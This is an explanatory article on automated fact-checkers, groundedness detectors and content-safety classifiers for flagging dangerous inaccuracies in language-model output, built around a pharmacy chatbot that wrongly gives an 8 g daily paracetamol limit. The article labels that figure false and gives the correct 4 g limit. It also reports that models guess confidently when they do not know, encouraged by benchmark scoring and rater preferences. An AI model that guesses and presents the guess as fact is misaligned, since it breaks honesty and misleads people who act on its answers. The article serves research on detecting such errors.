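# Fact-checking APIs and classifiers for flagging dangerous inaccuracies in generated text

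## What an automated fact-checker of AI text does

An automated fact-checker of AI text is software that checks a language model's writing and flags statements that may be wrong, usually before a person sees them. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on very large collections of text, and their answers are fluent whether or not they are accurate. Businesses now use these models in healthcare, law and finance. Marín (2026) points out in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that a false answer in these fields can influence a real decision.

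Such a checking system is called a detector. Some detectors are classifiers, small programs trained on labelled examples to sort text into a few categories, such as "supported" and "unsupported". Others are judge models, which are general language models given written instructions for checking. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model that wrote the text. Other detectors search the web or apply logical rules. Developers often reach a detector through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for sending a request to another program and getting a structured reply. The request contains the generated text and perhaps some evidence, and the reply contains a score or a verdict.

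Researchers call the errors "hallucinations", a word they use in two senses. It can mean a false statement that a model presents as fact, or a statement that the text supplied to the model does not support, even if the statement is true.

### Why language models state falsehoods fluently

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

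Kalai and colleagues trace this behaviour to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays do not, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday in training cannot tell the true date from the 364 others that would fit the sentence equally well. They turn this into a bound by considering a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. The model's rate of false output is then at least about twice its error rate on the quiz, provided that errors far outnumber truths and the model is well calibrated. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a freshly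 pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even when the text contains no mistakes.

The bound would not apply to a model that always replied "I don't know", but models seldom give that reply. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns zero, so developers who tune models for high scores end up with models that guess. Human raters may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and how training on their preferences passes the bias on to the model.

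*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof does not give an error rate for ordinary questions.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported on 17 November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, guesses 59% of the time when it does not know an answer (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). The figure comes from a test of factual recall. Jackson, Keating and colleagues built the test from 6,000 questions on 42 topics (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025), and the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

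Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so that 59% is not the share of all answers that are wrong. The best model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly and GPT-6.2 Astra somewhat fewer, so at least about 12% of Astra's responses to the whole test were plain errors. Not all strong models guess this often, since two of Google's Gemini 4 models have a rate of 4%.

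### Answering from documents

Developers try to reduce such errors by having the model answer from supplied text rather than from memory. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages relevant to the user's question, for example in a company's manuals. The system then gives the model the question, the passages and an instruction to answer from them. A detector can also compare the answer with these passages. The text used as evidence is called the source document, and an answer is grounded if the source document fully supports it, even if the document is wrong.

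Even when models are given source documents, they sometimes generate text that the documents don't support. *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists long inputs, irrelevant passages and complicated reasoning among the known causes.

A small case shows what can go wrong. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot has the leaflet for 500 mg paracetamol tablets as its source document. (Americans call the drug acetaminophen.) Under the leaflet's instructions, adults may take one or two tablets every 4 to 6 hours, at most 8 tablets in 24 hours, and never together with other products that contain paracetamol. A customer asks how to take the tablets, and the model generates this answer:

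An automated fact-checker should flag the dose limit in this sample of generated text: "Adults can take one or two 500 mg tablets every 4 to 6 hours. Do not exceed 8 g in 24 hours. Paracetamol has been on sale in Britain since 1956." The usual adult maximum is 4 g in 24 hours, and taking 8 g can cause serious liver damage.

The first sentence is correct. The second is dangerously false, because eight 500 mg tablets contain 4 g, and it would take sixteen to reach 8 g. The third sentence is true, but the leaflet doesn't give that date. The text also omits the warning about other products.

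The leaflet is realistic. Boots (2024), a British pharmacy chain, prints the same adult dose, limit and warning in the leaflet for its own tablets. The NHS's page for patients, *Paracetamol for adults*, gives the same limit of eight tablets, and NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board, gives the daily maximum as 4,000 mg. The NHS also warns against taking paracetamol with cold and flu remedies that contain it, because too much can damage the liver. Boots tells anyone who has taken too much to see a doctor at once, even if they feel well, because the damage can be delayed.

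### The five steps

A complete check of an AI-generated answer would pick out its claims, find evidence for each, reach a verdict, judge how severe any error is, and act on the result. Most working systems skip at least one of these steps.

A claim is a statement that can be true or false and is checked as one unit. The system that Lei and colleagues built at Microsoft splits an answer into sentences and drops those with no factual content. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024) recommends grading each sentence separately and also the response as a whole, since a sentence can lose its context on its own. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes the basic version of its free toolkit for such checks, which submits the entire answer for one verdict. For the paracetamol answer, that verdict should be "no", but it would not show which sentence was wrong.

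A detector doesn't need to search for evidence when the system has already retrieved documents. OpenAI's recipe treats the company's help articles as the source of truth. Without documents, a detector can search the web or work without outside evidence. A second check in NVIDIA's toolkit sends the model the same question again, twice by default, and tests whether the new answers agree with the first. This catches answers that change between attempts, as the birthday guesses did, but misses errors that the model repeats every time. Marín notes that a detector in a real product often has only the question, the answer and perhaps a source document, because a model rented through an API does not expose its internals and repeated questioning costs too much at scale.

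Many detectors reach a verdict through natural language inference, which means classifying whether a text implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Lei and colleagues count both "contradicts" and "does neither" as hallucination, so the 8 g limit, which the leaflet contradicts, and the 1956 date, which it doesn't mention, get the same label. They then recheck every sentence that passed, one name or other specific detail at a time, because they found that language models tend to judge a sentence by its general sense and miss details, such as an 8 g limit in a sentence that otherwise reads just like the leaflet.

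It would be useful here to estimate severity, meaning how much harm follows if a reader acts on the error, but none of these three systems does so. OpenAI's recipe gives a sentence 0 for accuracy if it contains "factual errors or unsubstantiated claims", whether the error is a poisonous dose or a wrong date. NVIDIA offers a rough substitute by letting developers turn the check on for important questions and leave it off for small talk, but this doesn't separate serious errors from minor ones.

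Finally, the system responds to any flag, which is the detector's signal that something may be wrong. The developer chooses the response. NVIDIA's toolkit can withhold the answer or send it with a warning that it may be inaccurate. Lei and colleagues instead have a language model rewrite the answer. Their rewriting step follows the detector's findings without checking them, so a mistaken flag can cause it to remove or alter a correct sentence.

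### Scores, thresholds and measures of accuracy

Many detectors return a support score, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how well the evidence supports a claim or an answer. The developer sets a threshold, and the system flags whatever scores below it. In NVIDIA's example configuration, the system refuses to answer when the score is below 0.5. This score can look more informative than it is, because the judge model only answers yes or no, and the toolkit converts the reply to a number so that developers can substitute other detectors. Trained classifiers do give graded scores, so the choice of threshold matters a good deal. Lei and colleagues found that the best threshold for the classifiers they tested varied between datasets.

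Raising the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct claims. Researchers describe this trade-off by counting four outcomes. In a hypothetical example, a detector checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of correct claims that it lets pass, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 85%, and random guessing would give 50%. Researchers prefer it to the overall share of correct decisions because wrong claims are usually the minority, so a detector can score well on that measure by flagging nothing. In this example, such a detector would be right on 90% of claims, compared with 89% for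 the real one.

Precision is the share of flags that are right. Here it is 80 of 170, or 47%, so more than half the flags are false alarms even though the detector looks good on the other measures. Precision is low because the base rate, the share of all checked claims that are wrong, is only 10% in the table. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be about 7% if 1% of claims were wrong and 89% if half were.

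AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong claim as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. If two wrong claims have support scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and two correct ones have 0.5 and 0.9, the wrong claim has the lower score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform badly at the threshold a developer picks.

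All these figures depend on where the test errors came from. Some tests use constructed errors, which a person or a model wrote on purpose, while others use real output, which models produced on an ordinary task and people labelled afterwards. In the two constructed sets that Lei and colleagues used, exactly half the examples are wrong by design. In their sets of real output, the share of wrong examples ranges from 12% (62 of 503 sentences) to slightly over half, partly because they counted any summary with less than a perfect consistency rating as wrong. Marín adds that when a model is told to write falsehoods, the text carries traces of that instruction, and a detector may be detecting those traces rather than the error.

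### Where the checkers came from

The first tools of this kind helped journalists check politicians' statements. In the mid-2010s, researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington built ClaimBuster, which scored sentences from US presidential debates by how much they deserved a fact-checker's attention. It automated only the selection of claims, and people did the rest of the fact-checking.

A separate line of work began with programs that summarise news articles. Their summaries read well but sometimes contradicted the article, so around 2019 and 2020 researchers built tests of consistency between the two. FactCC was a classifier that compared summary sentences with the article. QAGS generated questions from the summary, answered them from both the summary and the article, and compared the answers. SummEval collected human ratings that others could use to test their methods. A chatbot's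 answer can be checked against a retrieved document in the same way as a summary against its article, so the methods carried over easily once chatbots spread. Lei and colleagues tested their 2023 system on these same datasets.

The checks became products in 2024. OpenAI published its recipe in May, and Microsoft and Amazon each added a feature to their cloud services that year to check answers against source documents.

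## Unsupported, false and omitted: what a checker can and cannot find

A claim is grounded if the source document entails it, meaning that the claim must be true if everything in the document is true. A claim is true if it describes the world correctly. Comparing the claim with the document can settle whether it is grounded, but not whether it is true.

The pharmacy chatbot's answer about paracetamol supplies three of the four possible combinations. The fourth needs a leaflet with a misprint.

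| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | One or two 500 mg tablets every 4 to 6 hours | At most 8 g in 24 hours, if a misprinted leaflet gives that limit |
| Not grounded | On sale in Britain since 1956 | At most 8 g in 24 hours, with the correct leaflet |

A groundedness detector identifies which row a claim belongs in, but someone about to take the tablets needs to know the column. With the misprinted leaflet, the detector would pass the 8 g limit and flag the correct 4 g limit. With the correct leaflet, it would flag both the dose and the harmless date. However, FaithBench, a test set of faulty summaries, has a separate "benign" label for additions like the date.

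The table has no cell for the omitted warning about other products. A missing warning is not a claim, so a detector that checks the answer claim by claim will miss it.

Unlike Lei and colleagues' system, some schemes distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) does this for reports that teams of AI agents write about computer failures. It weights each claim by its type of evidence, so a direct reading from a tool counts for more than an inference. The score is the weight of the supported claims and any compatible extra findings, divided by the weight of all claims, with the weight of contradicted claims first multiplied by ρ, a number from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the paracetamol answer scores 1/3 if ρ is 1, and 1/2 if ρ is 0, the same as if it had left out the dose limit. Kamelhar calls ρ a contradiction penalty, but because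 ρ cannot exceed 1, a contradicted claim never lowers the score more than an unsupported claim of the same type.

### Hard cases

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the documentation for a commercial detector, treats each sentence as one claim and counts it as grounded only if the evidence entails all of it. A sentence saying that Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1975 is therefore ungrounded, although only the date is wrong. The rule errs toward flagging too much, which is safer, but a reader can't tell from the flag which part of the sentence is wrong.

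An outdated source can cause a checker to introduce an error. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a user asks for the current interest rate and the model answers 5%. The only source gives a rate of 4.5% as of July 2024, so the service flags the answer and changes it to "The interest rate is 4.5%." Strictly, neither version is grounded, because a rate from July 2024 doesn't establish today's rate. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the correction replaces a true claim with a false one. Including the date in the corrected sentence would avoid this.

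Other claims follow only from two passages together. The leaflet limits adults to eight tablets in 24 hours and gives the strength of each tablet as 500 mg, so the limit is 4 g, although that figure doesn't appear in the leaflet. A detector that checks one passage at a time may flag the correct limit. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) addresses this with a system that compares each claim with overlapping chunks of the source, then with the whole text, treating the first result only as a hint.

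An opinion is neither true nor false, but a statement about who holds it can be checked. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) studied biographies written by Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. One biography repeated a critic's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman from Wikipedia without naming the critic. Wikipedia supported only the claim that the critic had written those words. Five of the 30 unsupported facts that the paper examined in detail were subjective statements.

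Finally, a real citation can be attached to the wrong statement. In Google's documentation, a Wikipedia passage that names Toronto as the capital of Ontario supports that fact, but gives weaker support to the claim that the Government of Ontario says so. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a sentence that calls Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A program shortens this to the claim that "Miller" is an architect, a search finds a John Miller who designs buildings, and the detector reports support. Having a citation also doesn't indicate that a sentence is supported. Perplexity gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

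### From grounded to safe

Microsoft presents its service as a way to reduce the risk of "non-factual or fabricated outputs". The argument behind this is partly sound, because any claim that a true document entails is also true. But to conclude that an answer is safe to show, a developer needs to know that the document is true, current, complete and relevant to the question, and that the search program retrieved it.

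The first premise fails for the misprinted leaflet, and real sources contain such errors too. Min and colleagues found Wikipedia text crediting the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala with several awards for a film, while a table in Wikipedia showed only one. Perplexity repeated the wrong version. A document can also be accurate when written but become wrong later, for instance if the manufacturer starts selling the tablets at a different strength.

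The answer fails on completeness if the pharmacy's source is a short label that gives the dose but not the warning about other products that contain paracetamol. The chatbot could copy the label word for word, and a customer with a cold might still take a cold remedy that contains the drug. The answer fails on relevance if the customer asks about a six-year-old and the chatbot gives the adult dose, even though every claim in it is grounded in the source and true of adults.

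The premise that retrieval found all the relevant documents is the hardest to check from inside the system. Suppose the pharmacy also keeps a sheet with a lower limit for people with liver disease. A customer mentions having the disease, but the search program returns only the general leaflet. The detector compares the answer with the leaflet and finds nothing wrong, because it never receives the other sheet.

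Defenders of groundedness checks reply that groundedness is often faster and cheaper to check than truth. Google says its detector responds in under half a second, fast enough to check every answer a chatbot writes. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check a single short biography, and only against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues also argue that it makes more sense to check claims against a source the user trusts than against one global truth, because sources conflict.

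Methods that need little computation and no source also have limits. Marín examined embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar wording and subject matter close together. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the answers "Sydney" and "Canberra" have similar embeddings because both are Australian cities that fit the question. The method can detect an answer that uses vocabulary foreign to the subject, but not a wrong number in an otherwise normal sentence about dosage.

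The defenders' reply is convincing for a pharmacy, where a pharmacist can verify one leaflet and a detector can then compare thousands of answers with it. The reply is much weaker for a chatbot that searches the open web, where nobody has vetted the pages. Even in the pharmacy, vetting can only ensure that the documents are true, current and complete. Whether a document is relevant, and whether the system retrieves it, depends on each new question, so the pharmacist cannot check either in advance.

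### What the answer leaves out

An answer can meet all five conditions and still mislead. If the chatbot had written only its first sentence, which gives the dose as one or two tablets every 4 to 6 hours, the answer would be fully grounded and true but would omit the daily limit and the warning.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures precision, here the share of stated facts that have support, but not recall, the share of important facts that the text includes. A model can therefore raise its score by writing less. Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that includes her exclusion from the succession but not how she returned to it and became queen.

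*Beware of deception* (2023) calls a partly true statement a half-truth if it omits a detail that would significantly change its meaning. For example, a headline in India announced that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for the 2023 census, without mentioning that the government would provide them. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the label "undercutter" for cases where the evidence supports a claim locally but missing conditions or omitted facts defeat it. Its proposed method does not solve these cases.

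Omissions can be detected automatically, but this is a separate task from checking claims. A detector has to start from the source and decide which of its statements the answer needed. That depends on the reader's situation and on how serious the gap would be, and an entailment check can't determine either. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested detection on news previews whose headline and picture mislead because of what they leave out. Open models that process text and images often missed the problem, even with the full context available. After being trained to contrast the impression from the preview with the one from the full story, a model with 8 billion parameters matched or beat one with 235 billion.

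### What counts as one claim

A detector must also decide how much text to treat as one claim, and this choice can change the score for the same text. If it treats the whole paracetamol answer as one claim, the answer fails and scores 0%. If it checks each sentence separately, the leaflet supports one of three, or 33%. If it also splits the first sentence into three facts (the tablets contain 500 mg, adults take one or two at a time, and they wait 4 to 6 hours between doses), the leaflet supports three claims out of five, or 60%.

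A checker that judges large units of text can miss errors within them. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for financial questions, splits answers because an unsupported figure can go unnoticed in an otherwise well-supported narrative. Single sentences can have the same problem. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a detector tended to approve such compound claims when the evidence supported only part of them.

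However, there is no obvious place to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson use the example of a sentence about California and New York banning plastic bags, which yields one claim for each state. It could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". Trivial claims like the last one are always true, so they raise the score. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) found in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that FActScore depends on the splitting method and counts the splitter's mistakes against the model under test.

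After checking each claim, a system has to combine the verdicts. *Retromorphic Testing* flags the whole answer if a single claim fails. This is cautious, but false alarms accumulate. A detector with 98% specificity and independent errors will wrongly flag about half of all entirely correct answers that contain 35 claims, roughly the number in a biography written by ChatGPT. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) instead uses the harmonic mean of the support scores, an average that low values pull down sharply. Two claims at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give 0.25, below the paper's threshold of 0.5. But a longer answer with nineteen claims at 0.9 and one at 0.1 scores 0.64 and passes, even if the one bad claim is a lethal dose.

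### How FActScore and Claimify split text

Min and colleagues designed FActScore in 2023 to grade long answers. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity for biographies of 183 people. A language model broke each biography into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each, and people corrected the result. Other people looked up every fact in Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The FActScore is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. The early 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity scored 58% and 71%.

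They then automated the lookup. A program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, adds the atomic fact and has a language model answer "True or False?". When ChatGPT judged its own biographies without the passages, it estimated 90%, compared with the human figure of 58%. With the passages, its estimate fell to 65%. The method treats every fact as equally important.

Claimify, a 2025 Microsoft research system by Metropolitansky and Larson, extracts claims more selectively. It takes a question and an answer and works in four stages.

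1. A program divides the answer into sentences and attaches the surrounding sentences as context.
2. A language model discards sentences with nothing to verify, such as opinions and speculation. If a sentence mixes fact and comment, the model keeps the fact. It makes this decision three times, and the sentence survives if at least two attempts find something to check.
3. The model resolves pronouns and other ambiguities from the question and the preceding sentences. In "They will update the policy next year", it has to establish who "they" are, which policy is meant and which year. If readers would probably disagree about the meaning, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and drops it.
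4. The model splits what remains into claims that make sense alone, with inferred context in square brackets. After a question about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Researchers tested Claimify on 396 real answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They used GPT-4o both to extract the claims and to grade them, and checked samples by hand. The original text entailed 99% of Claimify's claims, compared with 89% to 99% for three other claim splitters. Claimify's claims covered 88% of the checkable details, so about one detail in eight never reached the detector. VeriScore matched Claimify on entailment but covered only 56% of the details.

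Some of these gaps could be dangerous. Claimify and Google's detector sensibly skip sentences that assert nothing, such as "Here is what I found." But Claimify also discards advice, such as a recommendation to take public transport. "Do not exceed 8 g in 24 hours" is grammatically an instruction, so a splitter with this rule might discard it unchecked, and a wrong dose limit could kill someone. Models also misapply rules about what to skip. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT skipped 46 of the 277 sentences that needed checking, or 17%.

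Dropping ambiguous sentences has a similar drawback. Microsoft's post introducing *Claimify* gives an example about contaminated water after floods in Derna, Libya. According to the example sentence, the United Nations found that the water had made many residents ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". Claimify could not determine whether that last remark came from the United Nations or the writer, so it discarded the entire sentence, including the clear claim about illness.

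### Lost conditions

Splitting can also turn a true sentence into a false claim. In an example from the same post, the World Trade Organization generally favours open markets but has supported trade barriers when member countries failed to meet their obligations. A careless splitter drops the condition and produces "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers". A detector would probably call this false, because plenty of evidence shows that the organisation works to reduce barriers. With the condition restored, it would probably call the claim true.

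A lost condition can be more serious in medicine. Without its second half, the sentence "Adults can take two tablets every 4 hours, provided they take no more than eight in 24 hours" permits twelve tablets a day, or 6 g of paracetamol. *Retromorphic Testing* therefore instructs its splitter to preserve negations, quantities, times and words such as "may" and "must".

Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often missing context changes a verdict. For each claim, they wrote a second version with as much context as possible, searched for evidence for both, and compared the verdicts. With Google searches, the verdicts disagreed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 12% to 13% of the other splitters' claims, so Claimify's careful handling of context gave it only a small advantage. Some of the disagreements may have arisen because the searches returned different pages for the two versions.

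### Whether splitting improves the verdicts

Splitting shows where an error is, but it doesn't reliably make the verdict more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy after splitting, at two to four times the cost, and mixed results for specialised classifiers. The paper recommends against splitting until there is a clear benefit.

Hu and colleagues compared three splitters, including FActScore's, on claims from Wikipedia and on real ChatGPT answers. The detectors were GPT-4o-mini and two classifiers, AlignScore and MiniCheck. The figures are balanced accuracy scores.

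| Detector | Text | Without splitting | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Wikipedia claims | 54.8% | 52.2% to 56.9% |
| MiniCheck | Wikipedia claims | 80.0% | 71.1% to 76.8% |
| MiniCheck | ChatGPT answers | 56.8% | 56.3% to 59.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT answers | 65.3% | 57.9% to 67.3% |

FActScore's splitter, which splits text into the smallest claims, gave the best result with AlignScore and the worst in the other three rows. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Smaller claims are easier to judge, which helps a weak detector, but every extra claim adds another chance of a bad split or a bad search result. Having GPT-4o look for errors in FActScore's splits and redo them recovered some of the loss, raising the 57.9% to 67.0%.

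Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suggest that whether splitting a claim helps depends on the evidence supplied with each piece. They split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that bore on each one. An open model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the original rumours. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.564 without splitting and 0.627 when each small claim came with its own evidence and a human verdict. A real detector has no human verdicts and usually has only one set of evidence for all the claims. When the model used its own verdicts on the small claims and the full evidence was repeated after each, F1 fell to 0.434. Matching the evidence to each claim, still with the model's own verdicts, raised it to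 0.596.

The most favourable results for splitting come from *CREDENCE* (2026), whose splitter must preserve names and reporting verbs such as "said". With a small model trained for the task, splitting improved accuracy on all five test sets. The gain was only 0.2 percentage points on FEVER, where most claims already contain a single fact, but 25.8 points on SciFact, a set of dense scientific statements. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that splitting helps most with weak detectors and complicated text. However, *CREDENCE* takes the majority verdict among the pieces, so it would rate a statement as correct if it contained two correct claims and one fatal dose.

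A detector can also split the text but keep the original context during the check. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) gives the detector each small claim together with its context. *The Warrant Gap* breaks a claim into questions such as who, when and where, then scores the evidence for each against the full claim. In the World Trade Organization example, the detector would then still have the condition about members' obligations when it judged the claim.

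## What makes an inaccuracy dangerous

A false statement is dangerous if people are likely to act on it and would come to serious harm by doing so. *AILuminate* (2025), the description of a safety benchmark from the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons, uses the OECD's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. For a claim in generated text, the probability has two parts, because a false claim does no harm until someone acts on it:

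expected harm = P(the claim is false) × P(someone acts on it) × severity

The table applies this to the pharmacy chatbot's answer about paracetamol. The numbers are invented, and severity is on a scale from 0 to 100. For the missing warning, the first number is the probability that the answer should have included it.

| Part of the answer | P(false) | P(someone acts on it) | Severity | Expected harm |
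|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 8 g in 24 hours | 0.99 | 0.05 | 100 | 4.95 |
| Missing warning about other products | 0.99 | 0.05 | 40 | 1.98 |
| One or two tablets every 4 to 6 hours | 0.001 | 0.9 | 40 | 0.036 |
| On sale in Britain since 1956 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.002 |

The date ranks last, although a detector that has only the leaflet has more reason to doubt the date than the dosing schedule. The 8 g limit ranks first, although most people with a headache never take enough tablets to approach any limit, so few readers would act on it. Based on these numbers, if the chatbot gave this answer to 10,000 customers, about 500 would take too much.

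Developers commonly use two kinds of automatic filter, and neither estimates all three factors. Content-safety classifiers flag harmful kinds of text, mostly without checking whether it is true. Fact-checkers flag false claims without estimating the harm they could cause.

### Content-safety classifiers

A content-safety classifier sorts text into permitted and forbidden categories, such as hate or instructions for making weapons. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a classifier with 12 billion parameters that reads a user's question or a model's answer and generates the word "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the category. Meta based 13 of its 14 categories on MLCommons' list of hazards. On Meta's English test set, the classifier flagged 69% of the answers that broke the rules and 11% of those that didn't.

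The "Specialized Advice" category covers answers that give specialised financial, medical or legal advice, or that present dangerous activities or objects as safe. The correct paracetamol limit of 4 g and the false limit of 8 g are both medical advice, so the first part of this definition doesn't distinguish them. The second part could catch the false limit, but only if the classifier had learned in training how much paracetamol is dangerous. A pharmacy's chatbot is meant to give medical advice, so its developer would probably switch the category off, as MLCommons' standard allows, and the false limit would then go unflagged.

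Meta acknowledges that some categories may require "factual, up-to-date knowledge" and gives defamation, intellectual property and elections as examples. The elections category covers incorrect information about when, where and how to vote. A classifier without outside sources can't check whether a town has just moved its polling station. Meta recommends more complex systems for uses highly sensitive to these hazards. Its examples don't include specialised advice, although medical guidance and tax rules also change.

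Under MLCommons' *AILuminate* standard, specialised advice on a medical, legal, financial or electoral matter is acceptable if it includes, anywhere in the text, a warning that it may be inaccurate or a suggestion to consult a professional. The guidance for human annotators on such answers is "do not evaluate for accuracy". An answer that gives the date of an election therefore passes if it has a disclaimer and fails if it doesn't, whether or not the date is correct. Adding "Ask your pharmacist if you are unsure" would make the 8 g limit acceptable too.

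Defamation is the only category in the standard whose definition requires a false statement. A model could therefore give wrong doses and still earn the top grade in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses. MLCommons does say it did not develop the list to assess the risk of actual harm. The disclaimer rule also has a practical advantage, because annotators need expertise to judge a dose but not to spot a disclaimer.

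These schemes handle election falsehoods differently. Meta gives them their own category, while version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark treats electoral information as specialised advice. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a classifier that is based on the MLCommons list but omits elections and disinformation, because that part of the standard is still unstable.

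Many tests of these classifiers measure whether they recognise a dangerous request, not whether they recognise a wrong answer. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested several classifiers on 1,100 high-risk medical questions and 1,000 harmless clinical ones. A small version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 98.6% of the high-risk questions and 7.4% of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46.0% and 0.2%. But a classifier that reads only questions should allow a harmless one such as "How many tablets can I take?", even if the chatbot's answer is dangerously wrong.

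Classifiers also miss many requests built on falsehoods. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested three generations of Llama Guard on prompts asking for misinformation, all of which the classifiers should have marked unsafe. Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in Igbo, a Nigerian language, while rates in other languages often exceeded 30%.

### Fact-checkers that count every error equally

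A score such as FActScore, which gives the share of supported facts, falls as much for a wrong date as for a wrong dose. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tested factuality scores on 6,733 questions with answers that the researchers had minimally altered to omit or falsify key information. Existing scores tended to be insensitive to the changes. New scores that weight each claim by its relevance and importance to the question detected them more reliably. *Beyond Precision* (2026) applies similar weights to the facts that an answer ought to contain, so leaving out an important fact lowers the score more than leaving out a minor one.

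A claim's importance to the question is different from the severity of getting it wrong. If a customer asks when paracetamol went on sale in Britain, the date is the most important claim in the answer, but getting it wrong harms nobody. An incorrect dose mentioned in passing could put someone in hospital, even though the customer didn't ask about dosage.

### Severity in clinical notes

Judging severity usually takes people who understand the consequences of an error. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check clinical notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of consultations, across 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A hallucination was a sentence in the note that the transcript didn't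 support, and an omission was a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of errors) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |

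Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, which is true of a single error. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of the major errors. Even a perfect detector would have missed them if it checked only the sentences in the notes.

Recording severity can also change which system looks better. One revised prompt produced slightly more hallucinations than the original, so it would have looked worse by that count alone, but most of the hallucinations were minor and the notes had fewer omissions, both major and minor.

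The team then rated the risk from major errors on a grid adapted from safety rules for medical devices. The grid combines the likelihood of an error, from under 1% to over 90%, with its consequence, which depends on both the injury and the number of patients, so that several deaths rank above one. It accounts for how often an error appears but not how often a doctor would notice it before acting.

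These error rates may not apply to current systems, because the study tested only a 2023 version of GPT-4. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the original prompts.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. Individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but that average could hide a dangerous error, since a single lethal mistake among a hundred trivial ones would hardly change it.

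### Severity in medical advice

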